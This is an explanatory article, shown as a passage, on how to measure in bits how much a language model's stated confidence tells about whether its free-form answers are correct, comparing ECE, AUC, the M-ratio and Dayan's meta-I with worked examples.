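# Measuring how much a language model's stated confidence tells about whether its open-ended answer is correct

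## Confidence, correctness and bits of information

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Psychologists commonly study it by having people answer a question and then rate how sure they are of the answer. If high ratings tend to go with right answers and low ratings with wrong ones, the ratings carry information about the person's performance. Researchers now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions and rate their confidence. One way to judge these ratings, drawn from information theory, is to measure, in bits, how much knowing the rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct.

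### One answer and one number

TriviaQA is a large collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) gives one of them as an example: "In which English county was Henry 1st born?" Suppose a model replies "Yorkshire" with a confidence of 0.9. The reference answer is also Yorkshire, so the reply counts as correct. An evaluator now has a short answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a verdict of right or wrong.

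Suppose next that the question comes with four options and the model assigns them these probabilities: Yorkshire 0.90, Kent 0.06, Hampshire 0.03 and Norfolk 0.01. The top probability is the same as before, but the evaluator can also see how the other 0.10 is divided, and that Kent is the best guess if Yorkshire is wrong. From the free-form reply, the evaluator can't tell which of England's other counties the remaining 0.10 belongs to.

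Collecting a confidence for each answer the model might have given would fill the gap only if those confidences formed a coherent distribution. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, explain that the confidences must sum to 1 because exactly one of the distinct answers is right. They drew 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions from one reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, and had the model rate its answers. The sum of its stated confidences over the distinct answers to a question differed from 1 by about 5 on average. For that model at least, separately stated confidences do not form a usable distribution, so the evaluator is left with the relation between the one confidence the model states and the verdict on the one answer it gives.

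### Calibration and discrimination

In a long run of such replies, the correctness variable Z is 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each incorrect one. Accuracy is the share of answers with Z = 1, calculated without using confidence.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with confidence 0.9, nine in ten are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines perfect calibration as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is confidence and Z = 1 means the answer is correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, whatever the confidence values are. Fleming and Lau (2014) make a similar distinction for people in *How to measure metacognition*. They call a general lean towards high or low confidence "bias", and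 the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones "sensitivity".

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n(m) / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

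Here the sum runs over the bins, n(m) is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and acc(m) and conf(m) are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The best possible value is zero. Because the formula takes absolute gaps, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, reports that current models are overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

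The common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half.

AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all correct–incorrect pairs

If three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and two incorrect ones have 0.9 and 0.5, there are six pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three pairs and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (3 + 1) / 6, or 0.67. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every incorrect one. The rule for ties matters because models tend to reuse a few round values. Before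 any extra training, the two models that Steyvers and colleagues tested gave confidences clustered around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published AUC values and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. When a model states its confidence can greatly affect the AUC. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence on mathematics problems had an AUC of 0.50 when given before solving the problem and 0.79 when given afterwards.

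A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right, and attaches a confidence of 0.9 to every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so the ECE is zero. But every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, and the confidences don't help a user identify the ten wrong answers. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, recalls the same point about a weather forecaster who is well calibrated but useless because they announce the yearly average chance of rain every day.

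*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares this model with a second imaginary one. The second model has an accuracy of 80%, and it reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, which looks much worse than zero. An evaluator who used ECE alone would therefore wrongly choose the first model, even though the second has an AUC of 1 and a user who noticed the pattern could identify every error.

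Even the constant model's perfect score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 50 of its 100 questions were easy and it got them all right, while it got 40 of the 50 hard ones right. Its stated confidence of 0.9 is then 0.1 too low on the easy questions and 0.1 too high on the hard ones. Matta and colleagues note that, in general, good calibration on a whole benchmark doesn't guarantee good calibration on its parts.

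Real confidence signals show a milder version of the same split. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found ECEs of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour, and 0.037 for one based on its internal states. These values are statistically indistinguishable, but the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each confidence bin departs from the overall accuracy. The ECE comparison is rough because each signal's figure pools a different set of questions.

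Steyvers and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, in which they changed only one step of the training. They trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to state confidences derived from how often ten sampled answers to a question agreed. One version learned to state the raw rate of agreement, while the other learned to state the accuracy that the researchers had observed at that rate. The second version's ECE was 0.27 lower, but its AUC differed by only 0.01, well within the noise. The correction therefore rescaled the confidences but left how well they separated right answers from wrong ones roughly unchanged.

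If a system's confidence only weakly separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, withholding the least confident answers also removes many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated system with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71, and withheld its least confident answers until only 5% of the remaining answers were wrong. This removed 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only when the AUC reached about 0.95.

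### Uncertainty in bits

The AUC describes a ranking. It does not give the amount of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence takes away, and for that one needs a unit of uncertainty. The bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. More generally, an outcome of probability p carries −log2 p bits of surprise when it occurs, so an outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit and one with a probability of one quarter carries 2. Binary entropy is the average surprise for something with two possible outcomes:

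H2(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p)

For correctness, p is the accuracy, and the result is the entropy of correctness, H(Z), which is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right for someone who knows only the model's overall accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.5 it is 1 bit, the maximum. At 0.7 it is 0.88 bits. At 0.9, a correct answer carries 0.15 bits of surprise and an incorrect one 3.32, but only a tenth of answers are incorrect, so the average is 0.47 bits. Entropy is symmetrical around an accuracy of 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.1 also gives 0.47 bits, and the entropy is zero whether the model is always wrong or always right.

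Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, with each value of Y weighted by how often it occurs. Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent and positive otherwise. It cannot exceed H(X), because Y cannot remove more uncertainty about X than there was. When X is correctness and Y is the confidence bin, mutual information is the answer-level metacognitive information of Steyvers and colleagues, who adapted it from a measure Dayan proposed for people making simple choices.

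A made-up example shows what "removing 0.2 bits of uncertainty about correctness" means. A model answers 200 questions and gets 140 right, an accuracy of 0.7, so the uncertainty about any one answer starts at 0.88 bits. The model gives a confidence of 0.9 to 100 answers, of which 93 are right, and 0.6 to the other 100, of which 47 are right. The uncertainty is H2(0.93), or 0.37 bits, within the first group and H2(0.47), just under 1 bit, within the second. The groups are the same size, so the average is 0.68 bits, and knowing the confidence removes 0.88 − 0.68 = 0.20 bits.

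One can picture this as a saving in message length. With the shortest possible code, sending a colleague the right-or-wrong marks for a very long series of such answers takes about 0.88 bits per answer, or 0.68 if the colleague already has the confidences.

The 0.2 bits is an average over all the answers. For answers with a confidence of 0.6, uncertainty rose from 0.88 bits to nearly 1, because the user has learned that these answers are close to a coin toss. That is useful to know, and the drop in the other group more than offsets the rise. The figure does not mean that the confidence exposes 20% of the errors or adds 0.2 to the accuracy. How much 0.2 bits matters depends on the initial uncertainty. It is less than a quarter of that uncertainty at an accuracy of 0.7, and more than two fifths at 0.9.

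Mutual information and AUC agree on Cacioli's two imaginary models. The first model's constant confidence of 0.9 removes none of the initial 0.47 bits of uncertainty, while the second model's confidence removes all of the 0.72 bits that go with an accuracy of 80%. But mutual information depends only on how the groups differ in accuracy, while AUC also depends on which group has the higher confidence. In the example with 200 answers, the AUC is 0.77. If the model had swapped its confidences, giving 0.6 to the mostly correct group and 0.9 to the other, the AUC would drop to 0.23 and the mutual information would still be 0.20 bits. A user who trusted the swapped confidences would be badly misled, which is a good reason to look at the AUC as well.

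### The functional sense of "metacognitive"

Cacioli defines metacognitive monitoring functionally, as the degree to which some signal in a system distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones. This definition fits the measures and doesn't require a separate second-order system that monitors the first, so calling the measures "metacognitive" doesn't imply that a language model has a mind that inspects itself. Research on metacognition in animals, which cannot describe their experience either, uses comparable measures.

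The wider field uses the term "metacognition" more loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition of it for language models. The survey also reports the view that these models have no real cognition or metacognition, and only appear to because of patterns in their training data. The functional definition leaves that dispute open, because a measurement of 0.2 bits would be the same on either view.

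Even in people, a good score on such a measure does not prove awareness. Fleming and Lau describe patients with blindsight, who respond to things they report not seeing. Some of these patients have a hunch that something is there, and their confidence can track their accuracy better than chance although they acknowledge no visual experience. Fleming and Lau also describe the opposite case, in which someone who hallucinates a target may be confident and wrong, and so score badly, while having a vivid conscious experience.

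## The measures built for people making fixed choices

Psychologists built many measures of metacognition for experiments in which a person makes the same two-way choice hundreds of times. In the experiment that Dayan uses as his main example, participants saw a striped patch for a tenth of a second, reported whether it tilted left or right, and rated their confidence. Researchers call the tilt report the type 1 judgement and the confidence rating the type 2 judgement. Each trial records the true tilt, the reported tilt and the confidence. For a free-form answer to a trivia question, an evaluator has only a mark of right or wrong and the stated confidence, and so can use only the older measures that need no other data.

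### Sensitivity in a two-choice task

The best-known of these measures, the M-ratio, is based on signal detection theory, which models how people tell two kinds of stimulus apart. The theory assumes that each stimulus produces a noisy internal reading on a single scale. Readings from left-tilted and right-tilted patches follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and the participant answers "right" whenever the reading is above a criterion. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the participant's sensitivity, or d′.

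Nobody can observe the readings, but two proportions are enough to recover d′. The hit rate is the share of right-tilted patches the participant called "right", and the false-alarm rate is the share of left-tilted patches the participant called "right".

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z, also called the probit, turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area below it. With a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31, the two z values are about 0.5 and −0.5, so d′, their difference, is about 1. A participant who leans towards answering "right" raises both rates, but under the model's assumptions d′ stays the same.

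### What meta-d′ and the M-ratio correct for

Sensitivity limits how much evidence a person has when rating their confidence in an answer. The confidence ratings of someone who sees the patches clearly will usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than those of someone who barely sees them, even if both are equally good at judging their own evidence. We therefore can't tell from a difference in their AUCs alone whether one person judges their evidence better or just sees the patches better.

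In 2012, Maniscalco and Lau proposed a correction called meta-d′, which is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the participant's confidence ratings. To find it, a researcher first calculates d′ and the criterion from the choices alone. The researcher then models an observer who bases both choice and confidence on the same reading, and whose confidence rises as the reading moves away from the criterion. For any candidate value of d′ and set of cut-offs between the ratings, the model predicts how often each rating will accompany right and wrong answers. A program searches for the values that make the observed ratings most probable, while keeping the criterion in the same position relative to d′.

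The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A participant with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75, which means their confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the confidence reflects all the information behind the choice. Ratios above 1 are possible, for instance when people realise just after pressing a key that it was the wrong one.

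In *Measuring metacognition*, Rahnev compared 17 measures on seven large datasets and found that many depend strongly on task performance and none has every property a researcher would want. In earlier work that he reviews, the M-ratio did not depend strongly on performance, whereas meta-d′ and the AUC did. Rahnev also applied the M-ratio's kind of correction to simpler measures, for example by dividing the observed AUC by the AUC that signal detection theory predicts from the participant's d′ and criterion. All seven datasets came from two-choice perceptual tasks, and his corrected measures need a d′, as the M-ratio does.

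### Language models on two-choice tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with the language models GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model did three tasks with two possible answers each. It judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model received 20,000 sentences for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others, one sentence per conversation.

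The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. All were reliably below 1, so each model's confidence reflected much, but not all, of the information behind its choices.

The experiment also showed that the AUC can mislead when comparing results across tasks. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each had a similar M-ratio on all three tasks, but their AUCs differed between tasks in the same pattern as d′. Across all models and tasks, AUC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral-Medium-2508 on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUC than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the positive-or-negative task. Servajean and Servajean chose that pair to make the point, and it differs in both model and task. When they compared models on the same task, AUC and M-ratio mostly agreed, even on the deleted-word task, where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other two models.

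### Why the M-ratio fails for free-form answers

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate require two classes of question and two possible responses, such as "left" and "right". A set of trivia questions like "In which English county was Henry 1st born?" has neither. Servajean and Servajean mention a workaround in which the answers are relabeled as "correct" or "incorrect" and meta-d′ is then fitted as usual, but they warn that this may break the method's assumptions.

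Cacioli used such a workaround in the first version of his paper, on 224,000 answers from four small open-weight models, with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence signal. He withdrew the M-ratio in a second version, dated July 2026, because with free-form answers d′ and meta-d′ are both computed from the same table of correctness by confidence, so their ratio is near 1 whatever the model does.

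One way to force free-form answers into the two-choice format is to treat correct answers like right-tilted patches and incorrect answers like left-tilted ones. The model made no two-way choice, so we have to derive one from its confidence. Confidence in the upper half of the scale counts as the response "correct", confidence in the lower half counts as "incorrect", and the distance from the middle serves as the rating. Both d′ and meta-d′ then measure how far apart the correct and incorrect answers lie on the confidence scale, with d′ cutting the scale in the middle and meta-d′ cutting it elsewhere.

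Suppose the confidence of incorrect answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that of correct answers with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation. Cutting the scale at 0, 0.75 or 1.5 gives different hit and false-alarm rates, but z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) is always 1.5. The M-ratio is therefore exactly 1. It would also be 1 if the means were 0.2 apart, which would make the confidence almost useless, or 3 apart, which would make it excellent.

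The ratio moves away from 1 only when the two distributions differ in shape. If the correct answers in the example had a standard deviation of 1.25, the three cuts would give 1.20, 1.35 and 1.50, and the M-ratio would depend on how the fitting procedure weighted them. Researchers can measure this difference in spread directly with a z-ROC, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut, with both rates converted to z-scores. For normal distributions, the z-ROC is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the incorrect answers divided by that of the correct ones. The slope is 1 when the spreads are equal and 0.8 in the altered example.

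Cacioli's four models had slopes between about 0.8 and 1.2, and the M-ratios from the workaround followed these slopes with a rank correlation of 0.95. Four models is a small sample, but 0.95 is the highest correlation possible when two of them are tied on one measure. The algebra is enough to establish the mistake without this correlation. The mistake also affected his results, because his comparison between models reversed direction when he replaced the M-ratio with a measure based on mutual information.

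### Dayan's meta-I

That replacement came from Dayan. His meta-I is the mutual information already described, between correctness (Z) and the confidence bin (B):

meta-I = I(Z;B) = H(Z) − H(Z|B)

The formula depends on the true tilt and the reported tilt only through Z, so it can be applied to a free-form answer once somebody has scored that answer as right or wrong.

Dayan proposed meta-I because of problems he saw with existing measures, not to handle free-form answers. Fitting meta-d′ assumes a model of decision-making that may not describe people's ratings, and the M-ratio still varies with performance and with a person's general tendency towards high or low confidence. He was most concerned with how finely people can grade their confidence. A person who can tell answers with an 80–85% chance of being right from answers with an 85–90% chance knows more than a person who groups them all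 as 80–90%. Meta-I captures this difference, while meta-d′ normally doesn't. In the tilted-patch data, meta-I rose on average as Dayan divided the confidence scale more finely, up to about ten levels, and the gain was largest for the faintest patches.

The overall level of confidence does not directly affect meta-I, but an extreme bias toward high or low confidence can reduce it by leaving most of the scale unused.

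Dayan works through one participant, who tended to report low confidence, in the easiest condition. This person judged 998 patches and got 855 right. Dayan split the ratings at 0.72, the point that gave the highest meta-I:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 415 | 5 | 420 | 0.988 | 0.093 |
| Low | 440 | 138 | 578 | 0.761 | 0.793 |
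| All | 855 | 143 | 998 | 0.857 | 0.593 |

(His text prints the low-confidence total as 548 in one place, but 998 − 420 is 578, and only 578 gives an entropy of 0.793.) The last step subtracts the weighted average of the two groups' entropies from the overall entropy:

meta-I = 0.593 − (420/998) × 0.093 − (578/998) × 0.793 = 0.094 bits

The participant made only five errors at high confidence, so an answer with a high rating was very likely to be correct. Yet the rating removed less than a sixth of the uncertainty about correctness, because the participant rated more than half of the answers as low confidence, and about three quarters of those were also correct.

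### Two yardsticks for the same number of bits

Whether 0.094 bits is a lot depends on what was possible, and Dayan offers two comparisons. One divides meta-I by the value expected of an ideal observer with the same d′, and the other divides it by the entropy of correctness:

meta-I1r = meta-I / meta-I(d′)

meta-I2r = meta-I / H(Z)

Dayan obtains meta-I(d′) by modeling an observer who picks the more likely tilt on each trial and reports the exact probability of being right. At a d′ of 1, this observer is right 69% of the time, and the reports carry 0.052 bits about correctness. The value rises with d′ at first, because clearer evidence gives the observer more to be confident about. It then falls, because when the observer is nearly always right, there is little uncertainty about correctness for the reports to remove. Meta-I1r plays the same role as the M-ratio, and the two agreed closely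 in the tilted-patch data.

They can both become hard to interpret when the confidence draws on information that the choice did not. Dayan simulated this by separating the person into an "actor", who makes the choice, and a "rater", who states the confidence and receives an extra clue about the right answer. The actor's d′ was 1 in both of these cases:

| Rater's extra clue | M-ratio | meta-I (bits) | meta-I1r | meta-I2r |
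|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy | 1.7 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Precise | 4.5 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.7 |

A meta-I1r of 12 means the confidence carries twelve times as much information as the actor's own evidence would have allowed. It is a poor measure of how close the rater comes to catching every error. Dayan prefers meta-I2r for that purpose, and by that measure, the rater with the precise clue removes 70% of the uncertainty about correctness.

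Only meta-I2r can be used with free-form answers, because H(Z) requires only the overall accuracy, whereas meta-I(d′) requires a d′, which free-form answers don't supply. The d′ can't be inferred from accuracy either. In an unbiased two-choice task, an accuracy of 69% corresponds to a d′ of 1, but that conversion assumes that someone who knows nothing would score 50%. It would give a negative d′ to a model that answers 40% of a set of obscure trivia questions correctly, even though such a model knows a good deal.

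Even in two-choice tasks, accuracy does not determine how much information an ideal observer could have. Dayan considers an observer who on each trial either knows the answer or guesses at random, and can tell which. To be right 69% of the time, this observer must guess on about 62% of trials. Uncertainty about whether an answer is correct starts at 0.89 bits and falls to an average of 0.62 bits once the observer's confidence is known. The confidence therefore carries 0.27 bits, about five times the 0.052 bits for the standard ideal observer with the same accuracy. Recalling a fact may well resemble this case more than judging a faint pattern, so a d′ inferred from accuracy would be a poor benchmark for trivia even if the conversion made sense.

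Cacioli points out that dividing by H(Z) adjusts for how many errors a model makes but not for how hard those errors are to detect. Two models with the same accuracy can differ in meta-I2r because one gives wrong answers that are far from correct and the other gives wrong answers that are close. Relative metainformation (RMI) instead uses the lowest and highest values possible at a given accuracy as its reference points, and it does not need a d′ either.

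### Fitousi's measures and the face-matching test

Dayan had tried meta-I on one perceptual dataset and on simulations. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) tested whether measures of this family agree with one another and with the M-ratio in new data from people. He defined four measures of his own and applied all except meta-I′ to the data. In the table, P is the distribution of confidence ratings on correct answers and Q is the distribution on incorrect answers.

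| Measure | Definition | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| meta-U | I(confidence; stimulus and response) | Stimulus, response, confidence |
| meta-I′ | I(response; confidence and stimulus) | Stimulus, response, confidence |
| meta-KL | Σ P log2(P/Q), summed over the ratings | Correctness, confidence |
| meta-J | meta-KL plus the same sum with P and Q exchanged | Correctness, confidence |

Fitousi introduced meta-I′ because he holds that Dayan's measure, meta-I, does not apply to tasks with more than two options. Cacioli disagrees, and he is right about the calculation, since the formula for meta-I works for any task where somebody can score the answers. But learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one only when there are two options.

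Meta-U and meta-I′ are of little use for free-form questions. An evaluator can estimate them only if the same few stimuli and responses recur many times, and a trivia set has a different right answer for almost every question. The two measures are also not equal in general, although Fitousi states that they always are because mutual information is symmetrical. Symmetry allows swapping the two sides of the mutual information, but these measures put the response on different sides. If a participant gives the same confidence on every trial, meta-U is zero, but meta-I′ is still positive if the participant does better than chance. Meta-I′ therefore mixes skill at the task with skill at judging one's answers.

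Meta-KL and meta-J can be computed for free-form answers, but their values do not measure how much uncertainty about correctness the confidence ratings remove. In the earlier example, where a model got 140 of 200 answers right, meta-KL is 1.20 bits, although the initial uncertainty about correctness was only 0.88 bits. Meta-KL also becomes infinite if some rating occurs with correct answers but never with incorrect ones, which can easily happen in a small sample.

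Fitousi showed people pairs of photographs and asked whether both were of the same person. Seventy participants took the Glasgow Face Matching Test, with 336 trials each, and another seventy took the harder Kent test, with 160 trials each. They rated their confidence from 1 to 4. He removed five participants from each group because the fitting procedure gave them a negative meta-d′, which would not be a problem with mutual information because it cannot be negative.

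Mean meta-U was 0.22 bits on the Glasgow test. The paper's figure for the Kent test is 20.37 bits, which is impossible because a four-point scale can't carry more than 2 bits. The accompanying statistics imply a value of about 0.37. Every pair of measures had a correlation of at least 0.53 on the Glasgow test and 0.68 on the Kent test. Fitousi concludes that the measures capture a single ability. The correlations are consistent with that, but he calculated all of each participant's measures from the same few hundred responses, so we should expect some agreement whatever they capture.

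The paper's M-ratios averaged 1.44 on the Glasgow test and 2.83 on the Kent test. Matthias Guggenmos, whose suggestion had earlier led Dayan to normalise meta-I, wrote in his signed, published review that he had never seen values in such a range. Fitousi attributed the Kent figure to the small number of trials.

Participants with M-ratios above 1 are called hypersensitive, because their confidence seems to contain more information than their choices. Guggenmos objected that measures based on entropy cannot capture hypersensitivity. He suspected, though he said he might be wrong, that hypersensitivity would lower the mutual information, making unusually good raters look like poor ones. Fitousi replied that the terms "hypersensitive" and "hyposensitive" don't apply to his measures, because they have no baseline corresponding to an M-ratio of 1. He added that in his data and simulations, the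 measures' values matched the M-ratios well above 1 too.

Dayan's simulation supports Fitousi on the suspected reversal, because meta-I rose from 0.10 to 0.62 bits when the rater's extra clue became precise. But Guggenmos is right that a number of bits alone cannot show that a rater is hypersensitive. Showing that requires comparing the bits with what the choices allowed, which requires a d′.

Guggenmos's other objection is harder to answer. In Fitousi's own simulations, observers with the same underlying metacognitive ability received different values depending on how well they did the task, so the same number of bits can reflect different abilities. Guggenmos wrote that this could make a measure useless in practice. He conceded that the M-ratio has the same weakness in principle, but pointed to evidence that it varies surprisingly little with performance in real data, which nobody had yet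 shown for the entropy measures. He thought the only sound remedy was to fit a model of how choice and confidence arise together. Fitousi accepted the objection and toned down his claims, but he kept the measures, partly because few such models exist for tasks with more than two options.

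## Calculating the measure from one answer and one confidence

Steyvers and colleagues developed a procedure for calculating Dayan's meta-I2r, the ratio of meta-I to H(Z), for models that give one answer and one confidence per question.

### From replies to a ratio

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Ask the model each question and record its answer and its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 and gave the model no sample questions to copy. Their software accepted only a number as the confidence and, for trivia, only a short piece of text as the answer.
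2. Score each answer, setting Z to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer key is enough for multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. For trivia, Steyvers and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, compare the answer with the reference answer, so any grading errors carry over into the measure.
3. Put each answer in a bin according to its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used the same 11 bins as for the ECE, each 0.1 wide. The first ten run from 0 to just under 1, which leaves the eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1.
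4. In each bin m, count the answers, n(m), and find the share that are right, acc(m).
5. Calculate the entropy of correctness from the overall accuracy: H(Z) = H2(accuracy).
6. Calculate the uncertainty that remains once the bin is known. This is the average of the bins' entropies, weighted by their share of the N answers: H(Z|B) = Σ (n(m) / N) × H2(acc(m)).
7. Subtract to get the answer-level information, then divide by H(Z) to get the normalised version:

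I(Z;B) = H(Z) − H(Z|B)

normalised answer-level information = I(Z;B) / H(Z)

Empty bins have no weight and drop out of the sum.

The ratio lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when every occupied bin has the same accuracy, because knowing an answer's bin then doesn't help predict whether the answer is correct. It is 1 when each occupied bin contains only correct answers or only incorrect ones.

If the model gets every question right, or every question wrong, H(Z) is zero and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. This isn't a fault in the model's confidence, since there was no uncertainty for it to remove. If the model gets almost every question right, or almost every question wrong, the ratio is defined but depends on very few answers. For example, a model with 998 right answers out of 1,000 has an H(Z) of 0.021 bits, and the ratio depends almost entirely on the confidence it stated for its two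 wrong answers.

Cacioli's meta-I2r is the same ratio, but he sorts his log-probability signal into eight bins with edges set by the data and subtracts an estimate of the value that chance alone would produce. His values are therefore not directly comparable with those of Steyvers and colleagues.

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and its stated confidence is always 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95. These values fall into three bins, and the other eight are empty.

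| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (low) | 200 | 40 | 160 | 0.20 | 0.722 |
| 0.85 (middle) | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.95 (high) | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.469 |
| All | 1,000 | 640 | 360 | 0.64 | 0.943 |

The bottom right cell is H(Z). The remaining steps are:

H(Z|B) = 0.2 × 0.722 + 0.3 × 1.000 + 0.5 × 0.469 = 0.679 bits

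I(Z;B) = 0.943 − 0.679 = 0.264 bits

I(Z;B) / H(Z) = 0.264 / 0.943 = 0.28

Knowing the confidence bin removes 28% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right.

The AUC comes from the same table. There are 640 × 360 = 230,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 163,500 of them, and the two tie in another 51,400. Counting each tie as half gives (163,500 + 25,700) / 230,400, or 0.82. Giving ties no credit would lower the result to 0.71.

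It is also possible to see which answers the 0.264 bits come from. This takes one more quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who believes a probability is b when it is really a:

D(a‖b) = a log2(a/b) + (1 − a) log2((1 − a)/(1 − b))

It is zero when b equals a and positive otherwise. Answer-level information is the average divergence between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy:

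I(Z;B) = Σ (n(m) / N) × D(acc(m) ‖ accuracy)

In the example, the low bin contributes 0.117 bits, the middle bin 0.018 and the high bin 0.129. The low bin holds a fifth of the answers but contributes 44% of the information, because its accuracy of 20% is far from the overall 64%. The middle bin contributes little because its accuracy of 50% is much closer to 64%.

### What the calculation ignores

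The stated confidence enters the procedure only at step 3, where it decides which bin an answer goes into. After that, the calculation uses the number of answers in each bin and the share that are right. It doesn't use the value of the confidence, or even the order of the bins. We can see the effect by keeping the three groups of answers from the example and changing only the confidence attached to each group:

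| Confidence for the groups with 20%, 50% and 90% right | I(Z;B) | Ratio | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.264 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 (the original) | 0.264 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 0.75, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.264 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.264 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in calibration. A model with stated confidences of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, while one with 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 is badly overconfident on half of its answers. Both get a ratio of 0.28 because their confidences sort the answers into the same three groups.

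Servajean and Servajean give an extreme case in which someone is 100% confident in every correct answer and 99% confident in every incorrect one. These confidences are useless as probabilities, but they separate correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly. With the 11 bins of Steyvers and colleagues, the two values fall into different bins, so the ratio is 1. If the values were 99% and 98%, they would share a bin and the ratio would be 0, even though the AUC would still be 1. So the claim that the stated values don't matter holds only if changing them keeps the same answers binned together.

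The fourth row reverses the confidences, as in the earlier example with 200 answers. The ratio is still 0.28, but the AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.18. Answers with a confidence of 0.95 are correct 90% of the time with the original model and 20% of the time with the reversed one.

Ignoring direction is defensible because reversed confidence carries the same information. Anyone who noticed the reversal could use it by trusting the answers with the lowest confidence. But noticing it requires a record of whether earlier answers were correct, which someone reading a single chatbot reply doesn't have.

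In the third row, only the two higher confidences have changed places, which is harder to notice than a complete reversal. The model's most confident answers are right half the time, and those at the next level down are right 90% of the time. The AUC drops to 0.56, not far above chance, and the ratio again stays the same.

### The link to log loss

The calibration and answer-level information in the table are both parts of an older score, log loss. Log loss measures how surprised, in bits, someone would be by the verdict on an answer if they took the stated confidence as a probability. For an answer with confidence c, the loss is −log2 c if the answer is right and −log2(1 − c) if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.95, for instance, the loss is 0.07 bits for a right answer and 4.32 bits for a wrong one.

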